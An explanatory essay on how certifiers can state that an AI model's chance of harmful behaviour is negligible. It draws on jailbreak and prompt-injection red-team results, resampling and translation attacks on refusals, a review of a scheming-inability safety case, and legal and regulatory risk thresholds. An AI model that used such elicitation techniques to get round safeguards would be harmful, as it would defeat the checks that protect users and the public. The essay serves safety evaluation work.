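# What counts as a negligible likelihood when certifying that an AI model cannot be made to do something

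## What does it mean to say a model cannot be made to do something?

Training on huge bodies of text gives some large language models knowledge or skills that their developers want to keep from at least some users, such as how to turn a software bug into a working attack, how to culture a dangerous pathogen, or where a private person lives. Before such a model is released to the public, someone usually has to state that nobody will get them out of it. The evidence comes mostly from red teams, groups of people or programs that try hard to make the model misbehave. They attempt elicitation, which means getting a model to show a behaviour, a capability or a piece of knowledge by prompting it, sampling many answers or training it further.

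However many attempts to make a model do something have failed, the next one may succeed. A certifier who writes that a model "cannot" be made to do it therefore means that the likelihood is negligible, and has to explain how small a negligible likelihood is and what evidence shows that the model meets that standard.

European data-protection authorities need such statements because they have to judge whether the chance of extracting personal data from a model is "insignificant". Developers need them when deciding whether to release a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5, which sets out the pre-release tests, describes attacks on the safeguards as essential to showing that the model was safe enough for general access. Outside evaluators also check developers' claims. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, attacked the Fable 5 safeguards before launch,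 and *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend.

### Inability, refusal and blocking

The word "cannot" covers three different claims, and evidence for one of them may be worthless for another.

One claim is inability, meaning that the model lacks the knowledge or skill. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes language models of 6.9 billion parameters whose makers filtered dangerous biology out of the training text. Their strong filter, a blocklist, removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in the final phase. Developers of biological models have also filtered their training data. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein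 Language Models* (2026), the data for Evo 2, a DNA model, excludes the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (such as animals, plants and fungi), and the data for the protein model ESM3-open excludes a large set of viral proteins.

Certifying that a model is unable to do something is attractive because, as the reviewers of the DeepMind argument point out, it avoids the harder problem of proving that the model's goals are good. But the claim covers only the model as released. Further training Evo 2 on the viral genomes left out of its original training data improves some of its dangerous capabilities. It is unclear how much of the lost ability this restores, because nobody knows how well an unfiltered Evo 2 would have done.

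Refusal is different because the model has the knowledge but has been trained to decline. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, an older open model. In the baseline run, none of the three automated judges counted any answer as a success. The researchers then sent each request 100 times, with the same wording and the software's default settings. A judge that looks only for stock refusal phrases found at least one non-refusal for every request. A second judge, a language model scoring answers against written criteria, found a success for half of them. Some of the outputs were incoherent or off topic, so the 100% figure deserves little weight. The 50% figure is harder to dismiss, and Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the training suppresses unsafe answers but does not reliably exclude them.

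With blocking, the model has the capability and might well use it, but something outside the model intervenes. Anthropic offers one underlying model under two names. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable as the version for all users, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and Mythos as the version for organisations that apply for access. In the June release, a monitor read the model's internal activations on all traffic and passed suspicious exchanges to a second model, which helped decide whether to block them. If an exchange was blocked, a weaker model answered instead on most interfaces.

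The model clearly had the capability behind those filters. With safeguards off, it produced a full working exploit in 221 of 250 trials on a test built around the Firefox browser. On another exploit-writing test, the filters flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns. For its red-team exercises, Anthropic picked tasks that weaker models could usually complete, so that a failure would point to refusals or blocks rather than a lack of skill. A red team trying to establish inability would have to design tasks where failure would point to a lack of skill.

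The conditions attached to each claim differ too. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) offers template wording for developers. To claim inability, a developer states that the system is not capable of serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". To claim restriction, the developer admits the capability and must also promise that nobody will modify the system to unlock it and that nobody will steal the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The template groups trained refusal with inability because both are internal to the model. That grouping seems a mistake for certification, because someone who wants to overcome an inability has to supply the missing knowledge, whereas asking Llama 2 again was enough to overcome its refusal.

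### Why "never" is rarely available

At each step a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

Pr(y | x) = Pr(y₁ | x) × Pr(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × Pr(y_L | x, y₁, …, y_{L−1})

The function that turns a model's raw scores into probabilities never returns exactly zero. Unless the operator cuts off unlikely tokens, every response of finite length has some chance of appearing, including harmful ones. The probability of harm on a given prompt is the sum of the probabilities of all the responses that count as harmful, and there are far too many of those to list.

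Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, observe that this sum is "rarely exactly zero" even in models with careful safety training. They asked Microsoft's Phi-4 for the ingredients of an explosive. Ordinary sampling found no harmful answers. With the same budget, a directed search through possible continuations proved that the probability of a harmful answer was at least 2.27 × 10⁻¹⁴ at temperature 1.0 (temperature controls how often the software strays from the likeliest token). The proven minimum fell to 3.59 × 10⁻³⁴ at 0.4, and the search found nothing at 0.2. If 2.27 × 10⁻¹⁴ were the whole probability, a service giving a billion answers a day to that one prompt would wait about 120 years on average for a harmful one, so a probability can be above zero and still too small to matter. The true probability may be much higher,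 however, because 2.27 × 10⁻¹⁴ is only a lower bound.

An operator could remove the randomness by always choosing the most likely token, so that each prompt has one fixed answer. It would then be possible to say that the model never gives a certain answer to a particular prompt, but not that it never gives that answer to any prompt, because there are too many prompts to check. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of just twenty tokens, and current models accept prompts many thousands of times longer.

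*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, 2023) shows that, under the assumptions of its theoretical framework, if a model has any nonzero probability of showing a behaviour, some prompts will trigger it, with a probability that increases with prompt length. The theorem establishes only that such prompts exist, and finding one might take an attacker an afternoon or too long to be practical. The result would not apply if training removed the behaviour altogether, which is another reason developers like claims of inability.

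### Per response, per prompt, per campaign

If zero is out of reach, the certifier needs a number, and the number needs a unit. The elicitation probability is the chance that a stated procedure elicits the behaviour. It comes in three units:

- Per response: the chance that a single sampled answer to a given prompt shows the behaviour.
- Per prompt: the chance that a prompt from a stated set yields the behaviour at least once in a stated number of responses.
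- Per campaign: the chance that one complete attempt by one attacker or red team succeeds, however many prompts it takes.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the term in the per-response sense. It reports that many prompts which nearly always draw a refusal still have a probability above zero, but below 1%, of eliciting the behavior.

The same model can look safe or alarming depending on how its harmful responses are counted. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five safety-trained open models 313 plainly worded harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When it was sampled 10,000 times per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. Errors by the automated judge may explain part of that rise. At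 this sample size, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for about 63% of safe prompts, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that picking the worst of many responses amplifies such errors.

Per-response probabilities also vary widely between prompts. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times, with no attempt at deception. For a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4 rose from 5.0 × 10⁻¹² with the original wording to 1.5 × 10⁻³ with the worst rewording, a factor of 300 million. A certificate based on the per-response probability for one wording therefore covers very little.

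Anthropic's tests of prompt injection, an attack that hides malicious instructions in material the model reads while working, illustrate the gap between attempts and campaigns. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Against Claude Mythos 5, it succeeded in 0.45% of attempts, but it succeeded at least once in 8 of the 40 scenarios. If each scenario counts as a small campaign of 200 attempts, the success rate is 20%. With extra safeguards, the per-attempt rate fell to 0.41%, while the number of scenarios with a successful attack rose to 11. Anthropic found that increase statistically indistinguishable from chance, but it shows that the two rates can move in opposite directions.

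Human campaigns are harder to count. In a public contest with prizes, attackers made about 100,000 attempts on an earlier model fitted with filters similar to Fable 5's. Two attempts at individual tasks succeeded, or roughly one in 50,000. The UK AI Security Institute, testing Fable 5 itself, had a technique for getting answers to single offensive-security questions within a few hours, which counts as one success in one campaign. The contest required whole tasks and did not let attackers rewind a conversation after a block, whereas the Institute's result concerned single answers, so the two results do not contradict each other and cannot be averaged. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, argues that single-attempt, multi-attempt and multi-turn success rates measure different quantities and should not be plotted on one curve.

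Whatever the unit, somebody has to decide what counts as the behaviour. In the main experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, translating requests into little-used languages succeeded 96.0% of the time according to a judge that looks for refusal phrases, but only 2.7% of the time according to a judge with written criteria. On one model, 31 of 50 final responses just translated the request back into English.

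Memorised text is easier to judge, since an output either matches the passage or does not. *PrivacyGuard* (2025), a framework for privacy audits, counts a text as (n, p)-extractable if a user who queries the model n times has at least probability p of getting it word for word at least once. A passage with a 0.1% chance of appearing in each response has a 50% chance of appearing at least once in 693 queries, so it is (693, 0.5)-extractable.

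### Exposure

That last figure comes from a formula that certifiers can hardly do without. Call the probability per response p, and call the number of responses that the certificate has to cover the exposure, N. One response avoids the behaviour with probability 1 − p. If the responses are independent, all N avoid it with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one occurrence is

1 − (1 − p)^N

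The expected number of occurrences is the number of responses, N, times the probability per response, p. A probability of one in a million per response is negligible over a few hundred responses.

| Probability per response | Exposure (responses) | Expected occurrences | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 in a million | 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in a million | 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |
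| 1 in a billion | 10 million | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 in a billion | 3.65 billion | 3.65 | 97% |

At ten million responses a day, a behavior with a one-in-a-million chance per response occurs about ten times a day. The last row covers the same daily traffic over a year, with a chance of one in a billion per response.

The two right-hand columns are easy to confuse. In a footnote, Angell and colleagues consider a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, and equate the daily chance of a harmful output with the expected number, which is 1. The two are approximately equal only when N × p is small. In this case, about 37% of days would have no harmful outputs, and about 26% would have two or more.

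Real prompts have different values of p, so Jones and colleagues calculate the chance that at least one prompt produces the behavior as 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N). They found that this chance can be high even when no single prompt is very dangerous. N must also count the same kind of prompt that p describes. If p describes requests for help with a cyberattack, then N is the number of such requests, which may be a tiny part of the traffic.

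Independence is the less reliable assumption. For the prompt-injection test above, with a 0.45% success rate per attempt and 200 attempts, the formula predicts success in 59% of scenarios, or about 24 of the 40. The attacker broke only 8. Its successes were concentrated in those scenarios, and it failed in the other 32 on all 200 attempts. A person who learns from each refusal can instead succeed more often than the formula predicts, because the probability of success rises as the campaign goes on. The expected number of successes does not depend on independence, provided that p is the true average over the responses in question.

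### Threshold and confidence

Suppose a certifier states, with 95% confidence, that the probability of some behaviour is below one in a million per response. Readers often confuse the two small numbers in this statement, the one in a million and the 5% left over from the 95%.

The negligible-likelihood threshold is one in a million. If the probability of eliciting a behaviour is below that, the certifier treats the behaviour as one the model cannot be made to show. Somebody has to choose the threshold based on the exposure and how bad a single occurrence would be. Copyright researchers also have to choose a threshold, but theirs is a minimum for saying that something can be elicited. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) counts a passage as extracted once its probability reaches a minimum set by the researchers.

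The 95% confidence level means that, over many such tests, the certifier's method sets an upper limit at or above the true probability of misbehavior at least 95% of the time. It does not mean that the model misbehaves in 5% of cases or that it has a 95% chance of being safe.

The explosives test on Phi-4 shows the trade-off between the confidence level and the upper limit on the probability of harm. Nazeri and colleagues obtained about a dozen responses by ordinary sampling, and none were harmful. At 95% confidence, that result was compatible with a harm probability as high as 26.4%. At 99% confidence, the same formula gives a limit of about 36% for the same responses. A certifier who wants a lower limit at the same confidence has to collect more responses, and even a very large sample would not settle whether one in a million is small enough.

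## When does the law treat a small chance as no chance?

Courts were deciding which chances are too small to matter long before language models needed certifying. The Latin maxim *de minimis non curat lex* ("the law does not concern itself with trifles") covers part of this question. Something is de minimis if it is too small for the law or a regulator to take into account.

The maxim covers both trivial harms that have certainly happened and serious harms that are very unlikely to happen. The US Congress dealt with the first kind in 1981, when it allowed steel companies extra time to meet clean-air deadlines if any breaches of their existing court-approved settlements were de minimis. Certifiers face the second kind, because a model teaching someone to culture a dangerous pathogen would be a serious harm, and only the chance of it can be small.

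The term doesn't specify how small something must be. The Justice Department's *Steel Industry Compliance Extension Act of 1981* (1981), a memorandum on the steel law, defines it as "negligible" or "insubstantial or inconsequential", but these are synonyms and don't set a threshold either. The decided cases are more informative.

### A cricket ball and a harbour fire

On 9 August 1947 a batsman at Cheetham Cricket Club in Lancashire hit a ball out of the ground and injured Bessie Stone, who was standing in the road outside her house, just under 100 yards away. The ball had cleared a fence whose top was about 17 feet above the pitch. Two people who had been members for more than 30 years agreed that they had never seen such a hit there. Miss Stone sued for negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. She lost at trial but won in the Court of Appeal. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest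 court, found for the club in *Bolton v Stone* (Porter, Normand and colleagues, 1951).

The club could hardly call the accident unforeseeable, since balls had reached the road before. Lord Porter answered that foreseeing a possible injury is not enough and that "there must be sufficient probability to lead a reasonable man to anticipate it". None of the judges put a figure on the probability, but one of them, Lord Reid, later wrote that balls had gone into the road about six times in 28 years and that a mathematician would have expected an injury once in "so many thousand years". If one escaping ball in a thousand hit somebody, for example, an injury would happen on average about once every 4,700 years.

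Fifteen years later Lord Reid made clear that a low probability had not settled the case by itself. He was giving judgment for the Privy Council, a court in London that heard appeals from Australia. In October 1951 the engineers of a ship called the Wagon Mound had carelessly spilled a large quantity of furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where welders were repairing two other ships. A fire broke out, probably because hot metal fell on something floating in the oil, and it badly damaged both ships. The trial judge found that the Wagon Mound's officers would have thought a fire possible "only in very exceptional circumstances", and he rejected the negligence claim.

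Reid overturned that part of the decision in 1966, in *Overseas Tankship v. Miller Steamship Co. (Wagon Mound No. 2)*. He held that a reasonable person neglects a small but real risk only for a valid reason, such as the considerable expense of removing it. The cricket club would have had to raise its fences or stop playing there. The engineers only had to stop the spill, which was an offence and was already costing the ship money. Reid added that the club would almost certainly have lost if playing cricket had been unlawful.

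So the cost of prevention affects which risks a person may neglect, although it does not matter for every conceivable risk. Reid set aside possibilities so "far-fetched" that no reasonable person would pay them any attention. Above that level, a developer that could remove a one-in-a-billion chance of a dangerous answer by switching on a filter it already had would struggle to call the chance negligible. If the only remedy were to withdraw the model from every user, the same chance might be acceptable. (European data-protection law also takes effort into account, but there it is the effort an outsider would need to identify someone.)

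The seriousness of the harm matters too. In *Lewis v Wandsworth London Borough Council*, Stewart (2020) took from the earlier cricket case the rule that a court must consider the chance of an accident, how serious it could be and what could be done to avoid it. The claimant had been walking beside a pitch in a London park when a ball hit her in the eye. A lower judge awarded her £16,911.84 because the council had put up no warning signs. Stewart reversed the decision, mainly because anyone on the path could see grown men playing cricket and would assume they were using a hard ball. People whom a model's answers might harm usually cannot see the danger in this way, so developers can't rely much on this part of the reasoning.

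The council also relied on its safety record. The park had at least 10 million visits a year, and a parks officer employed since 1989 knew of no similar injuries elsewhere in the borough. Stewart criticised the lower judge for ignoring statistics on how often people played there, and he thought the evidence supported the view that an accident was a remote prospect. But he held that a lack of known injuries was "by no means sufficient" to clear the council. Lord Reid had warned in 1951 that clubs could not simply rely on "past immunity". Similarly, a clean result in a red-team test is evidence about the size of the risk but is not sufficient by itself, and its weight depends on how many opportunities there were for something to go wrong.

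### Trifles that a regulator may overlook

In American administrative law, the question is usually whether an agency may ignore something small that a statute plainly covers. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. set out the modern rule in *Alabama Power v. Costle* (1979), after the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) exempted plants emitting less than 50 tons of any pollutant a year from parts of a permit process. The court held that, unless Congress has been "extraordinarily rigid", an agency probably has implied power to make exceptions where regulation would achieve little or nothing.

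In American administrative law, an agency cannot use this power merely because the costs of regulation exceed the benefits, as Williams (1987) later explained in *Public Citizen v. Young*. Reid, by contrast, allowed the cost of prevention to excuse a real risk. "Too small to matter" and "not worth the cost of fixing" are therefore separate justifications, and a certifier who relies on cost needs rules that permit it.

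Judge Harold Leventhal applied the idea of trifles to plastic bottles that same year. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had refused to allow drinks bottles made with acrylonitrile, a chemical that had harmed laboratory animals. By law, the maker of a "food additive" had to show that it was safe before the FDA could approve it, and additives included substances that could reasonably be expected to get into food from packaging. The second law of thermodynamics implies that any two substances in contact will mix to some extent, so the definition, taken literally, could cover every food container.

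In *Monsanto Company v. Kennedy* (1979), Judge Leventhal held that Congress could not have intended the FDA to regulate a chemical in a bottle merely because a trace of it might enter the drink. The FDA had to find "with a fair degree of confidence" that more than insignificant amounts did so. A language model presents a similar difficulty because its probabilities are rarely exactly zero. The case is a useful precedent for going on to ask whether those probabilities are large enough to matter.

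The bottle makers tested their newest bottle with a method that could detect 10 parts per billion and found no acrylonitrile in the liquid. Older bottles contained more of the chemical and leaked measurable amounts, so the FDA projected that the new ones would leak a little too. Leventhal accepted that officials may act on an amount too small to detect if they can predict it by "a meaningful projection from reliable data". By the time he ruled, chemists could detect 0.1 parts per billion, and new evidence supported the FDA's conclusion about the bottle already tested. Monsanto's expert maintained that bottles with even less of the chemical might not leak at all, and the court sent the case back for the FDA to reconsider.

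The hundredfold improvement in detection shows the weakness of defining "none" as "none that we could find". A bottle could pass one year and fail the next, even though nothing in it had changed. Similarly, a model certified because a weak red team found nothing could fail when a better team tests it.

### One in a billion, one in a thousand, one in 19 billion

Unlike the disputes over bottles and air pollution, which concerned small quantities, the U.S. Supreme Court's Benzene case (*Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*, 1980) concerned the chance of a fatal disease. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) wanted to lower the limit on benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1, because benzene causes leukaemia. The Court struck down the new limit. A safe workplace need not be "risk-free", and OSHA had to find that workers faced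 a significant risk before it could regulate.

The lead opinion, by Justice John Paul Stevens, gave two examples of what "significant" might mean. A one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant, but a reasonable person might well think the risk significant if regularly breathing petrol vapour containing 2% benzene carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of death. Stevens left the agency to decide where to draw the line between the two.

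Those figures can't be compared directly, because one is a chance per drink and the other is a chance from regular exposure. Someone who has five drinks of water a day for 70 years has about 128,000 drinks. At one in a billion per drink, the chance of dying comes to about one in 7,800, which is only eight times smaller than the risk that a reasonable person might find significant, rather than a million times smaller. Anyone who uses the case's "one in a billion" as a threshold for single responses would also be ignoring the number of exposures, a mistake the exposure formula is meant to prevent.

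Seven years later the FDA learned that approving a product with a much smaller risk could still be unlawful. It had approved two cosmetic dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, although both caused cancer in laboratory animals. A panel of government scientists had estimated the lifetime cancer risk to users at no more than one in 19 billion for the orange dye and one in nine million for the red. If all of the roughly 240 million Americans at the time had faced these maximum risks, the expected number of cancers over their lifetimes would have been about 27 from the red dye and about 0.01 from the orange.

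The FDA called these risks "so trivial as to be effectively no risk", since both were well below its proposed benchmark of one in a million. Williams agreed that they were trivial but ruled against the FDA, "with some reluctance". The Delaney Clause, a provision on colour additives that Congress passed in 1960, barred officials from approving a dye once they had found that it caused cancer in people or animals. A neighbouring provision let officials weigh exposure and other factors when judging different dangers, so Congress had evidently known how to grant discretion and had chosen not to do so for cancer. The EPA later tried a similar argument for pesticide residues in food and lost in another appeals court in 1992 (EPA, 1996).

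Congress had reasonable grounds for such a strict rule. The health secretary, Arthur Flemming, had told it that nobody knew how to establish a safe dose of a carcinogen, and several members thought people could easily do without the dyes. An absolute ban on a model capability is likewise easiest to defend when nobody can reliably measure a small chance and few legitimate users would miss the capability.

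But the strict rule could make people less safe. Williams pointed out that a manufacturer barred from using a dye with a one-in-20-million risk of cancer might legally switch to one with a one-in-10-million risk of some other toxic effect. A rule that rejected any AI model with a detectable chance of one kind of harm could likewise lead users to choose a model with a greater chance of another kind.

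### What carries over to certifying a model

A certifier should begin with the wording of the statute, contract or developer policy that requires the certificate. If it requires reasonable safety, the certifier can use a threshold for negligible likelihood. Even a one-in-19-billion chance may be too high if the wording rules out a behaviour altogether. The safety-case template's claim of inability has to hold however anyone modifies or uses the system. That is close to an absolute requirement, and a test result expressed as a small probability cannot satisfy it as written.

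Someone bound by absolute wording may try to get round it by changing what the words mean. After the dye litigation began, the FDA announced that a dye could cause cancer in animals without "inducing cancer" in the legal sense, if the risk was small enough. Williams rejected this as the same argument "in a new guise". A certifier could do the same by defining the prohibited behaviour so narrowly that none of the answers a red team obtained would count.

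The burden of proof matters as much as the wording, because it determines who loses when the evidence is poor. It fell on different parties in these disputes:

| Dispute | Who had to prove something | What they had to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Cricket balls and the harbour fire | The injured party | That a reasonable person would have guarded against the risk |
| Benzene at work | The regulator | That workers faced a significant risk |
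| Drinks bottles, once classed as additives | The manufacturer | That the material was safe |
| Exemptions from air-pollution permits | The regulator | That the exempted cases really were trivial |

Suppose a red team has run too few tests to learn much about a model. The benzene rule would let the model go ahead because nobody has shown a significant risk, while the rule for food additives would make it wait. "We found no evidence that the model can do this" would satisfy only the benzene rule. The food-additive rule seems to fit certification better, because a certificate gives positive assurance to people who did not run the tests.

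Incentives also affect what evidence reaches the decision-maker. The Sydney fire led to two lawsuits with opposite results. The wharf owners lost the first because the court found the fire unforeseeable. Reid explained that their own manager had let the welding continue, so proving that anyone should have foreseen the fire would have implicated him and could have defeated their claim. The shipowners in the second case did not have this problem, and they brought different evidence about the same oil. Developers who supply most of the evidence about their own models also have reasons to avoid some questions.

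None of these courts fixed a probability below which every risk is negligible. Under Reid's approach they could not have, because whether a risk is negligible depends on the harm and the burden of avoiding it. The available figures are also less certain than they look. Williams noted that risk assessors have to fill gaps in the data with assumptions, and that choosing those assumptions is partly a matter of policy. He accepted "one in 19 billion" as accurate only for the purposes of the case.

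A flexible standard has advantages over a fixed number. A fixed number would treat an insulting answer and a working pathogen protocol alike, or else require a separate number for every harm. It would also let a developer stop improving a model once it had passed, even if the remaining risk were easy to remove, whereas Reid's rule would still press the developer to remove it.

Flexible standards make outcomes hard to predict. Appeal courts reversed the result in all three negligence cases described here, twice in the first, and Reid thought that Miss Stone's case was "not far from the borderline". The trial judge in the harbour case said that different minds would reach different conclusions. Flexible standards are also open to abuse, since someone who wants to release a product can always argue that prevention costs too much.

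Courts can manage without a set number because they usually rule after an accident, on one set of facts, and can order compensation if the defendant misjudged the risk. A certifier has to decide before release, for a model that may answer millions of people, and money may not repair the damage. That is a strong reason for certifiers to commit to a number in advance.

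## Which numbers do safety regulators treat as negligible, and how did they choose them?

Many regulators that approve products in advance publish the level of risk they treat as negligible. Three of the best-known thresholds are one in a million, but each uses a different unit.

| Field | Threshold | Unit | Origin | How firms show compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer-causing chemicals (US) | 1 in a million | One person's extra chance of cancer over a lifetime | A figure the FDA picked in 1977 for drug residues in meat | Risk estimates, often from animal studies |
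| Workplaces and industrial sites (UK) | 1 in a million | One person's chance of death per year | Comparison with everyday risks | Good practice, plus any further precaution that is reasonably practicable |
| Aircraft systems | 1 in a billion | Average chance per flight hour of each catastrophic failure condition | The accident rate of the 1960s, divided among possible failures | Failure analysis, design rules and engineering judgement |
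| Sterilised medical products | 1 in a million | Chance per item that a living microbe remains | General acceptance in the industry | Measured kill rates, extrapolated |
| Fruit and other plant goods in quarantine | 32 in a million | Chance per insect of surviving treatment | A 1939 proposal for fruit flies | About 94,000 treated insects with no survivors |

### One in a million over a lifetime

After traces of a cancer-causing herbicide turned up in American cranberries in 1959, the US health department asked the National Cancer Institute how to tell which doses of such substances were safe. Nathan Mantel, a statistician there, needed a definition of "safe" to work out how many laboratory animals a safety test required. Mantel and Bryan (1961) settled on a risk of one in 100 million, shown with 99% statistical assurance, and gave no derivation. Mantel later said, "We just pulled it out of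 a hat" (quoted in Kelly, 1991, *The Myth of 10-6 as a Definition of Acceptable Risk*).

The FDA needed a figure for negligible risk when it regulated diethylstilbestrol, a drug that made cattle grow faster but could cause cancer. The law allowed a carcinogenic animal drug only if it left no residue in food, so the FDA had to specify how sensitive a test for residues must be. It based the required sensitivity on a level of risk that it regarded as "essentially zero". The 1973 proposal set that level at one in 100 million, a figure taken from Mantel and Bryan, and the final rule of 1977 set it at one in a million. Rodricks, a former FDA scientist, recalls in *When Risk Assessment Came to Washington* (2019) that Peter Barton Hutt of the FDA changed the figure after "extensive discussions".

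Under this approach, the risk level determines how sensitive the test has to be. This avoids the problem with the acrylonitrile bottles, where the meaning of "none" changed whenever chemists got better instruments. A certifier could likewise accept a red team's clean result only if the team can show that it would probably have detected the behaviour if it occurred at the threshold rate.

One in a million then spread to pesticides, groundwater, incinerators and hazardous-waste sites. Kelly, a toxicologist, objected that regulators had misread it. For the FDA, "essentially zero" marked the level below which officials would stop asking questions, and the agency had stated that this was not the most residue anyone should accept in meat. Later agencies turned it into a target. Kelly compares this to setting a motorway speed limit of one mile an hour because nobody could measure whether a car was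 moving more slowly than that. The inability to measure slower movement would make it sensible to call such a car "stationary", but the motorway limit would still be absurd.

Kelly's conclusion that the figure had no sound scientific, social or economic basis rests partly on a telephone survey in 1991. None of the officials she reached at agencies using the number knew where it came from. The FDA had asked for public comments on it and received two. Poor record-keeping doesn't make a threshold wrong, and Kelly was more concerned about the billions of dollars spent cleaning up waste sites. Her evidence that regulators were inconsistent is more damaging. Target risks for arsenic differed by a factor of a million between EPA regulations, and an analysis of 132 federal decisions found that regulators in practice tolerated a risk of about one in 10,000.

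The EPA's 1990 rules for waste sites treat lifetime cancer risks between one in 10,000 and one in a million as generally acceptable, with one in a million as the "point of departure". (Both figures lie between the two examples in the Benzene case.) A lawyer who helped draft the rules explained that a single strict figure would have eliminated some clean-up methods before anyone could compare them.

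The range applies to each person's risk, regardless of how many people are exposed. It corresponds to 0.01 to 1 expected cancers among 10,000 people living near a waste site, and would correspond to 240 to 24,000 among the 240 million Americans in the dye example.

### One in a million per year, and as low as reasonably practicable

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), published its first guidelines on tolerable risk after a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, recommended the guidelines in 1986 because the public had too little information to understand how officials regulated nuclear safety. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) applies the same approach to hazards in general.

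Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a chance of death above one in 1,000 a year for workers, or one in 10,000 for the public, as unacceptable in all but exceptional cases. It calls a yearly risk below one in a million "broadly acceptable" for both groups. Risks between these limits are tolerable if they bring benefits and the people responsible keep them as low as reasonably practicable.

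HSE chose one in a million a year because a person's chance of dying from any cause averages about one in 100 a year over a lifetime, so the extra risk would increase it by one part in 10,000. Electricity carries a risk of roughly one in a million a year, and people accept it because they want light and heat. This argument is better than Mantel and Bryan's, but it shows only that people accept such risks when they get something in return. HSE's figure is also much less strict than the FDA's, because one in a million a year adds up to about one in 14,000 over 70 years.

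The principle of keeping risks "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, goes back to a 1949 coal mining case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. The court held that a mine owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to remove it. The owner may leave out a precaution only if that burden is in "gross disproportion" to the risk, so a precaution whose burden slightly outweighs its benefit is still compulsory. In guidance for its inspectors, HSE gives no formula for "gross", but it expects owners to bear a greater disproportion as the risk rises. Whether a firm can afford the precaution is irrelevant.

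The duty still applies below one in a million, but firms have less to prove. For risks this low, HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites with major chemical hazards, lets them rely on relevant, up-to-date codes and established good practice. A similar threshold for AI would determine how detailed a developer's argument had to be, but, like Lord Reid's rule, it would not excuse switching off a safeguard that is easy to use.

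HSE doesn't treat the number as decisive, either. In the late 1990s the public's risk of death from gas was about one in 1.5 million a year, below the line, but HSE still took enforcement action because some landlords were putting their tenants at risk by skipping safety checks. It also has a separate criterion for large accidents, because the average risk to each person can be low even when a single accident could kill many people. HSE considers the risk of an accident at a single industrial site killing 50 or more people intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year.

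Suppose a chemical plant has a one in 5,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 50 of its one million neighbours. That is the limit of what HSE would tolerate, yet each neighbour's average risk is one in 100 million a year, a hundred times below the "broadly acceptable" line. Anyone certifying that a model won't help with a biological weapon faces the same problem, since the average risk to each person could be tiny even though the possible death toll is enormous.

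### One in a billion per flight hour

Aviation regulators set their number for a "catastrophic failure condition", meaning a failure or combination of failures that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, traces the figure to British officials who were certifying Concorde in the 1960s. They reasoned as follows:

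1. Severe accidents from all causes happened about once per million flight hours, or 10⁻⁶ per hour.
2. Roughly 10% of them came from faults in aircraft systems. That gives 10⁻⁶ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁷ per hour for all such faults together.
3. An aircraft has at most about 100 catastrophic failure conditions. An equal share for each is 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour.

The Concorde standard had set only the total, 10⁻⁷. The British authority added the last step, dividing that total among failure conditions, because adding up the probabilities of every hazard proved impractical. The three inputs are an approximate accident rate, a rough estimate and an assumption made for convenience. With 1,000 failure conditions, the same total would have required a limit of one in ten billion for each.

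The total matters because small probabilities add up across a fleet. Suppose 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, for a total of 90 million hours. A single failure condition at the limit would have about a 9% chance of happening in that time. If all 100 conditions were at the limit, the expected number of catastrophes would be nine. A certifier who sets a separate threshold for each dangerous behaviour of an AI model therefore also needs to count the behaviours.

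A one-in-a-billion event is too rare for test flights to reveal, so manufacturers calculate its probability from the failure rates of parts. If two independent systems each have a one-in-100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that both fail in that hour is one in ten billion. This multiplication is invalid if a single fire or maintenance error could disable both systems, and the FAA expects manufacturers to look for such common causes.

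A low calculated probability is never enough by itself. Apart from narrow exceptions, a single failure must not be able to cause a catastrophe, however improbable the manufacturer believes that failure to be. A calculated probability of one in a billion is also insufficient if experience indicates that the event can happen. For highly integrated systems that depend on software, the FAA also wants evidence about the development process, because methods designed for simpler equipment may miss errors in the requirements or design.

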